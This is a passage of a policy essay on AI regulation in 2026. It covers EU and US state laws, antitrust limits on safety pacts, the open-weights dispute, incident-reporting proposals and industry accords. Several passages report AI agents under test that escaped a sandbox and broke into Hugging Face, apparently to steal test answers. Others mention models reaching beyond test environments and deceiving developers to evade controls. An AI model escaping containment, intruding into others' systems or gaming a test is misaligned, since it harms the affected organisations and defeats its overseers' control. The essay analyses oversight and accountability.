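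### What the AI Act requires of open-weight developers

The Act exempts some open-weight developers from preparing the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and for businesses building on their models. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model freely. A licence that bans commercial use, for example, does not qualify. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

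The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Under the Code, signatories also normally send a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before putting such a model on the market. This is particularly useful for open weights, because a regulator can ask questions while the developer can still hold the model back.

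The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the line. DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek built R1, uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The result is about 3.3 × 10^24, or a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the line as having systemic risk, but unless it does so, an efficient developer can build a very capable open-weight model and keep the exemption.

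The Act also does little about people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning takes far less.

### Questions from Brussels, but no fines

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, examine models and order changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also fine a company up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model.

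The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others covered copyright and transparency. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) says the copyright and transparency questions were aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the AI Office or published training summaries. Those companies may therefore be getting more attention, though a letter is a fairly mild consequence.

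In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, when they escaped from a computer system meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

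In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a powerful threat against a closed model, but with an open-weight model the Commission could only stop the developer and hosting sites from offering further downloads.

The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the duties apply to models on the EU market, and some of OpenAI's agents were running on a model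 it had not released.

### California and New York

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies and a way to shut down their models. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026.

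SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it does not specify how safe a model must be. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill explains that developers must describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The Seoul commitments set no financial penalty for a breach.

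A large developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments, on or before the day it releases the model. This covers open weights, because the law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as a release. The rule improves on the White House commitments, which set no deadline, but a company can still publish the report and the weights on the same day.

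New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
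| Revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | Over $500 million a year |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or less if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Penalties possible from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

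SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with full duties under the law, and a much smaller share for the largest. The maximum was $10 million until late in the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators also exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

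The computation threshold matters more for open weights. By the estimate above, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took less than 40% of the computation needed to reach SB 53's threshold, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3%. The law would not have required developers of models like these to publish anything, however dangerous the models might be.

#### Two early tests of SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI had rated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as high risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that this rating triggered a requirement for extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied in narrower circumstances, but admitted that the framework's wording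 was "ambiguous". There is no public sign that the state penalised the company.

The Hugging Face break-in was a more serious test. Mission Local reported that a state emergency official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It was doubtful that the break-in met all of these conditions.

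The same definition leaves a large gap for weights. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises SB 53 as making theft of a frontier model's weights reportable if it results in death or injury. A company whose closed model leaked onto the internet might therefore not have to tell the state until someone was hurt. The requirement of actual harm, which legislators added late in the process, was a mistake.

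At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, as Sidley notes, so officials should eventually know more than the public. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this information as a main benefit of the law because it can help governments write better rules. That is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but officials need enough expertise and access to check what companies tell them.

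#### Attempts to override the states

Congress could override state AI laws such as SB 53. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 remained in force.

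A newer proposal, the bipartisan draft Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it in Congress. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a national AI safety board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that maximum rate, the penalty for a single violation would exceed California's maximum after four days.

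### False promises as deception

Consumer protection law can apply to promises that no AI law required. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection regulator, considers a statement deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. It has used this rule since the 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies, many of which were voluntary.

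The same reasoning should work for AI safety when the statement is specific. If a developer wrote in a model card that it had tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and it had not, that would be a false statement of fact. A broken promise is harder to prosecute, because the company may have meant it and then changed its mind. A regulator has a better case if the company kept advertising the promise after breaking it. A statement such as "We will release responsibly" is too vague to support either kind of case.

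Investors have similar protection. American securities law forbids misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, though investors who sue usually have to show that the company knew the truth or was reckless. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued after the chief executive broke the company's published ethics code, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because it considered the code a statement of aspirations. Courts would probably treat many AI principles the same way. In 2024 two investment firms paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI, but those cases did not concern safety.

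Two American states have sued OpenAI. Florida sued over ChatGPT in June 2026, with claims including deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation. The suit names the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

California's suit of 16 November more directly concerns voluntary safety promises. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state argues that OpenAI actually ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI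 of acknowledging more than 80 losses of control to investigators while disclosing only 27 publicly.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI published an account of the attack and says it has since tightened internet restrictions and monitoring. The state also accuses the company of withholding details from investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

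The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and seeks $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in total, but courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. A widely repeated safety claim could therefore cost a company far more than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

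Other authorities are considering similar action. A coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that its conduct may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). There are also reports of a federal investigation into several developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

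A court's judgment would come too late to undo the release of open weights, and a developer that promises nothing faces little risk under this kind of law.

### When competition law forbids restraint

In September 2026 Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois asked leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. Such a pact could be illegal, depending on its terms. US law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually don't weigh the benefits of an agreement to fix prices or limit output before condemning it. The EU's founding treaties forbid agreements that limit "technical development".

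Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court would not accept an argument that competition itself was harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike a sincere safety pause, that agreement was bad for the public, but the fine shows that regulators will punish rivals for jointly holding back a technology.

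An agreement to withhold weights would be especially risky because free models compete with paid services, so companies that sell access to closed models would profit from the agreement even if they made it for safety reasons. The table is a rough guide to how American law would probably treat different kinds of cooperation.

| What companies do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agree not to publish weights, or to pause together | High | Customers lose products that rivals would have offered |
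| Tell each other their release plans | High | It makes secret coordination easier |
| Refuse to deal with a developer that will not join | High | It looks like a boycott |
| Write common safety tests in an open process | Lower | Each company still decides what to release |
| Share newly discovered flaws and threats | Lower | It helps companies protect users without limiting supply |
| Jointly ask a government for a compulsory pause | Low | American law protects petitions to government |
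| Decide separately to withhold a model | Low | There is no agreement |

Because petitioning the government carries little legal risk, executives who signed an open letter asking for a compulsory pause would be on firmer legal ground than if they agreed with each other to pause.

The Frontier Model Forum has kept to the safer kinds of cooperation. In March 2025 it announced that its six members, including Meta, had agreed to share information about threats, worrying new capabilities and flaws in their models. The agreement did not require them to delay releasing a model. Such information is most useful to open-weight developers before they release a model. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese open-weight developers were not part of the agreement.

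Government support makes cooperation between companies safer in practice, but does not automatically make it legal under antitrust law. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California on stricter emissions limits, then dropped the case a few months later. AI companies that want more certainty can ask the department to review a plan in advance, or ask Congress for an exemption. Any joint restraint under the White House accord of autumn 2026 raises the same legal question.

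It is hard to know how much competition law has held AI companies back, because they have also had strong commercial reasons not to pause, and the law gives them a respectable excuse. Nuclear utilities faced less of this problem because most had local monopolies when they founded INPO and were not competing for the same customers.

### Does liability make companies promise less?

If companies can be fined for breaking their promises, they have a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Prosecutors can more easily prove a violation when a promise sets a precise threshold than when it uses a word like "substantially," whose meaning the company's lawyers can dispute. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows how ambiguity can help a company.

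There is some evidence that this happens. Meta gave legal uncertainty as a reason for refusing to sign the European code. Anthropic describes its compliance with SB 53 in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which may help it keep ambitious goals apart from enforceable duties. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons and had been relaxing the policy since 2024.

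The timing of other changes counts against the objection. xAI removed its capability thresholds in August 2025, and Google DeepMind loosened its framework the same year, before anyone could fine them under SB 53 or the AI Act. They might have been preparing for the new laws, but they were willing to weaken promises that carried no legal penalty. About two dozen companies also signed the European code, knowing that the Commission would soon be able to enforce the duties behind it.

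OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request is encouraging, though partly self-interested. OpenAI was under investigation, and a law that also binds its competitors puts it at less of a disadvantage than a promise it keeps alone.

Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do less testing if they must report what their risk assessments find but no law sets how thorough those assessments must be. They recommend minimum requirements for the assessments, and suggest letting companies combine or anonymise some reports so that finding a problem does not lead directly to punishment.

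The objection is therefore strongest against laws that enforce only what a company has chosen to say. It is much weaker against the AI Act, under which Meta has the same basic duties as the companies that signed the Code. New York's legislature originally passed a similar minimum duty, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but this ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

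## The dispute over open weights in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 American officials were considering restricting Chinese open-weight models as a group, a blunter measure than any of these laws. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter against restricting open models, which more than 270 organisations eventually signed. By 28 July Anthropic had explained why it disagreed with the letter, a new industry alliance had promised open security tools, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development.

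### Kimi K3 and the Hugging Face break-in

That summer the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The release triggered the industry's campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

American officials suspected that Chinese laboratories relied on distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, considered this intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models. The administration was considering sanctions against the laboratories,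 and some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Companies had good reason to take this talk seriously, because Anthropic had just suspended two of its newest models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) found few rules and little transparency behind these decisions.

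On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. When Hugging Face investigated, closed AI tools blocked the analysis because they could not tell the company's staff from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own computers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

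Supporters of open weights emphasized this episode, in which closed models attacked a company and an open model helped it recover. The software company Red Hat cited it as a reason for signing the letter. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) went further, claiming that Hugging Face had been able to fix the problem "only because of their access to open models".

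That is probably an overstatement, because a closed-model developer can give vetted security teams special access. The Next Web notes that Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing. But such a programme helps only organisations that joined before an attack, and Hugging Face needed help at once.

### What the letter argues

The signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* begin with open-source software, which companies and the American military now depend on. They then make five claims for open weights:

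1. Organisations can use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying the highest prices for every task.
2. Competition increases among model developers, and also among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications.
3. Customers keep control of their data and of what they build with it, so no provider can lock them in.
4. Defenders get models comparable to those of attackers, which they need to detect, simulate and respond to threats.
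5. Society depends less on a few closed models, which attackers can breach and which can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

The claims about access, competition and control are mainly economic, and even Anthropic accepts them with small reservations. The argument that openness makes AI safer therefore depends on the claims about defence and concentration.

The comparison with open-source software has the same weakness as Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness. Outsiders can help fix faulty code, but they cannot remove a dangerous ability from copies of a model that people already have.

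The argument about concentration is better. A customer that relies on one closed model is in trouble if the provider withdraws it or blocks legitimate work, and Hugging Face's experience is a good example. This is a reason to have several capable models available, including some open ones, but it does not show that publishing any particular model is safe.

The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. That position is fairly easy to defend, since many measures fall between prohibiting open models and leaving them alone. The signatories take no position in the letter on whether the law should require tests before release.

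It favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for most products but works poorly for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

The signatories ask the government for four things:

- computing power for startups and researchers;
- investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools;
- no "premature restrictions" on open models;
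- care not to treat ordinary distillation as theft.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found the signatories' defence of distillation surprising. They distinguish it from unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models, and want targeted rules for those. They do not explain what evidence would make a restriction on open models timely rather than premature.

No signatory promises to test a model, publish results or hold anything back. The list includes many Western developers of open-weight models, and they missed an opportunity to make a promise such as publishing safety tests before releasing weights. That might have made restrictions look less necessary.

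### From 25 signatories to more than 270

Microsoft launched the letter with 25 signatories. They included Meta, Mistral and Nvidia, which publish model weights, as well as Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft stopped adding names after the total passed 270.

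Microsoft's final list also includes Amazon and SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models. Ten of the 16 companies that made commitments to the Biden White House are on it. Anthropic is the most prominent company missing from the list. Moonshot is not on it either, which is unsurprising because Moonshot is Chinese and the letter is about American leadership.

OpenAI's signature was less of a reversal than it looks. Only days earlier, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as allies in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI had also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", and had asked for a national framework for evaluating new models. The letter doesn't rule out such a framework, and signing it didn't require OpenAI to publish the weights of its best models. Google, which keeps Gemini closed, was in much the same position.

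After OpenAI and Google signed, people paid more attention to Anthropic's absence than to any company that had signed. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the missing names were "far more interesting" than those on the list. An open letter can therefore put pressure on companies that don't sign it. In this case the pressure was to support a policy position, which a company could do without making any model safer.

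#### The commercial interests

Axios observed that closed-model labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. He later accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Another commentator, quoted by The Next Web, thought Anthropic held back because open weights compete with its "corporate economic strategy".

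The signatories had interests too. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and cloud companies rent out the computers. Businesses that build applications want cheaper models. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in startups that would struggle to train a leading model themselves. Lee's company competes with closed-model developers.

Both sides had strong interests in the outcome, so those interests are a poor guide to who was right. Anthropic's support for a bill in Massachusetts is better evidence of its motives. The version it endorsed would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A company that wanted only to hinder open-model competitors would have little reason to ask for outside tests of its own models,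 although a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible. But it thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published *Our position on open-weights models* on 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

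Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Whether anyone publishes the weights hardly affects this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have harmful goals. He thinks these risks may be greater with open-weight models than with closed ones.

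Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would help with neither fear. An authoritarian government would carry on, and the people likely to plan an attack are not legitimate American businesses. Amodei admits a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but says this was never his goal. This part of his reply is convincing, and it puts his position closer to the letter's than it seemed from much of the argument that week.

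| Question | The letter's signatories | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Do open weights bring economic benefits? | Yes | Yes, though it limits the claim about competition to some uses |
| Do they make AI safer? | They may be one of the most important ways to do so | Not necessarily, and the opposite is at least as likely |
| Should the government ban them? | No | No |
| What should it do about distillation? | Protect normal use and target unlawful extraction | Crack down on industrial-scale operations |
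| Should it require tests before release? | No position | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Should it restrict chip sales to China? | No position | Yes |

Their most important disagreement is over whether wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a strong reply to the letter, whose signatories argue mainly from cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Open weights could easily help defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology.

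Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to settle such questions, but tests can answer only part of them. A test may show that a model can help design a weapon without showing how fast hospitals and vaccine makers would respond. He also doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. For an open-weight model, failure might amount to a ban on publication, because the developer could not count on filters or monitoring to reduce the risk. Someone can therefore oppose a ban on all open-weight models and still support blocking the most capable ones.

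His other two measures also have commercial consequences. A crackdown on distillation would make it harder for competitors to learn from Anthropic's models, and tighter chip controls would cost Nvidia sales. Neither would stop a developer that already had the chips and data to train a dangerous model from publishing it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include the Chinese government, to work. He thinks this is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Without such an agreement, mandatory tests would have the same weakness as voluntary promises, because a developer outside the system could still publish its model.

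### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On the day of Anthropic's reply, Nvidia and 36 other organisations announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to give defenders open models and tools that they can inspect and run themselves. Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, CrowdStrike and SpaceX's AI business were among the founding members, and the alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August. Cybersecurity Dive points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are not members, although their agents had caused the best-known recent break-ins.

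Members contributed many pieces of software. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes several:

- Nvidia published NOOA, a research framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace, and OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can see and do.
- Microsoft offered PyRIT, which automates attempts to make a model misbehave.
- Mistral released Shieldstral, a model that classifies unsafe content, under a permissive licence.
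- Uber published parts of a system that reconstructs an agent's actions and already monitors over 200,000 agent sessions a day.

Some of these tools, including PyRIT, predate the alliance. They can still help a company keep its own agents under control, whether it runs open or closed models, but they do little to stop someone who downloads weights to misuse them.

#### The SAFE proposal

The alliance's most interesting proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. It is modelled on NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems in the United States. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August.

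Members would have to report when an AI system entered someone else's computers without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation. They would also report some near misses and preserve evidence, such as the agent's instructions and actions. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the deadlines:

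| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

These duties are much more precise than most voluntary commitments in AI. The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report a break-in even if its agent had apparently treated the target as a simulation. If OpenAI had joined, it would clearly have had to report its attack on Hugging Face, which a Californian official said did not meet the threshold for a compulsory report under SB 53.

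Companies that do join may hesitate to report, because the draft gives them no formal legal protection if they disclose something damaging. In aviation, by contrast, the American regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations to NASA. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of security firms that exchange information about threats every day, but it is weaker evidence of what a model developer would do after its own agent had attacked a customer.

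The Linux Foundation says SAFE is meant for shared learning, not blame or enforcement. That should encourage honest reports, but it leaves little to deter a company from hiding an incident, particularly when the first reports are confidential. SAFE also depends on reports from the organisation running an agent. The developer of an open-weight model would normally learn of a problem only if that organisation told somebody, and a criminal using the model would not report it.

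#### Rules for members, and results so far

The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites members to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape advice to policymakers. It lists no safety duties for members, and in early September it included SAFE only as a request for comments. A developer could therefore publish the weights of a dangerous model without breaking any of the alliance's published rules. Nvidia's announcement calls for "strong safeguards" and "rigorous evaluation" alongside openness, but does not require members to provide them.

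In September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects for competing companies. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the move on 14 September. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) had reported it nearly two weeks earlier, in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, and raised the concern that a single company had largely directed the alliance. The move should reduce Nvidia's control, but it does not make the alliance neutral about open weights, because the foundation had signed the letter itself.

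So far the alliance has produced software and a good draft. It is hard to find public evidence that any company has adopted SAFE or reported an incident through it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on a different danger. It says that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It also says that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

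They asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would let the world slow development later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The 2023 call for companies to pause came before anyone had worked out how to verify that they had stopped.

On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. Willison gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August, and it later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

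Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by company.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These percentages are approximate because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Only a small minority signed, even at Anthropic, though many others may have agreed without signing or never have been asked. The seniority of the signatories is more impressive than their number. The statement was also partly a company position as well as a protest by worried staff. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

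Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that advanced AI could well destroy humanity, complained that the wording was too soft. "Emerging risks", for example, could mean agents that hack companies or machines that replace humans. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but argued that so many senior people would not have signed without it. He is probably right, but the ambiguity means that the signatures do not show how much danger the signatories see, or when they would want to use the brake.

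The request was modest, and the signatories made no commitments about their own work. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

#### Could a slowdown work with open weights?

OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" within a few days. The two texts are compatible, because the letter opposes premature restrictions while "Pacing the Frontier" calls for tools that governments might need later. But a system for slowing frontier development would eventually have to cover open-weight developers too.

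By December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one. If closed-model developers paused for six months while open-weight developers continued at their usual speed, the open models would catch up about halfway through. For the rest of the pause, the most capable public models would be open-weight ones, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

That calculation assumes that open-weight developers would not slow down as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that those in China, at least, would, because a slowdown by American companies would leave them weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. How much they would slow depends on how heavily they rely on American work, which was one of the questions behind the dispute over Kimi K3. Lifland and colleagues present their proposals as tentative.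 They suggest that it may be better to start with American rules and then extend them abroad, the reverse of the order in their earlier plan.

#### What followed

The statement helped make slowing down a normal subject for the heads of AI companies. In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed with it, and both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

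Neither promise was a commitment to slow down. In *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators to bank regulators, who are effective because the government backs them with serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Whether he would delay the sale is a fair test of priorities, although a company that lets critics inspect it still takes on a real burden.

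Later that autumn, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Amodei, meanwhile, had moved on to proposing laws. His principles for legislation include outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A legal speed limit would be much closer to what the employees had asked for than a private standards body, because companies could not abandon it whenever a competitor pulled ahead.

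## The White House accord and outside assessors, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, while Amodei and others were still arguing about how to pace AI development, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, a new promise to their government, has one page of text and one of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

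Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The accord therefore deals largely with how companies keep their own models under control. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the main new promise was to let outsiders check their work.

### Four layers of control

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each is supposed to set up four layers of controls and audits.

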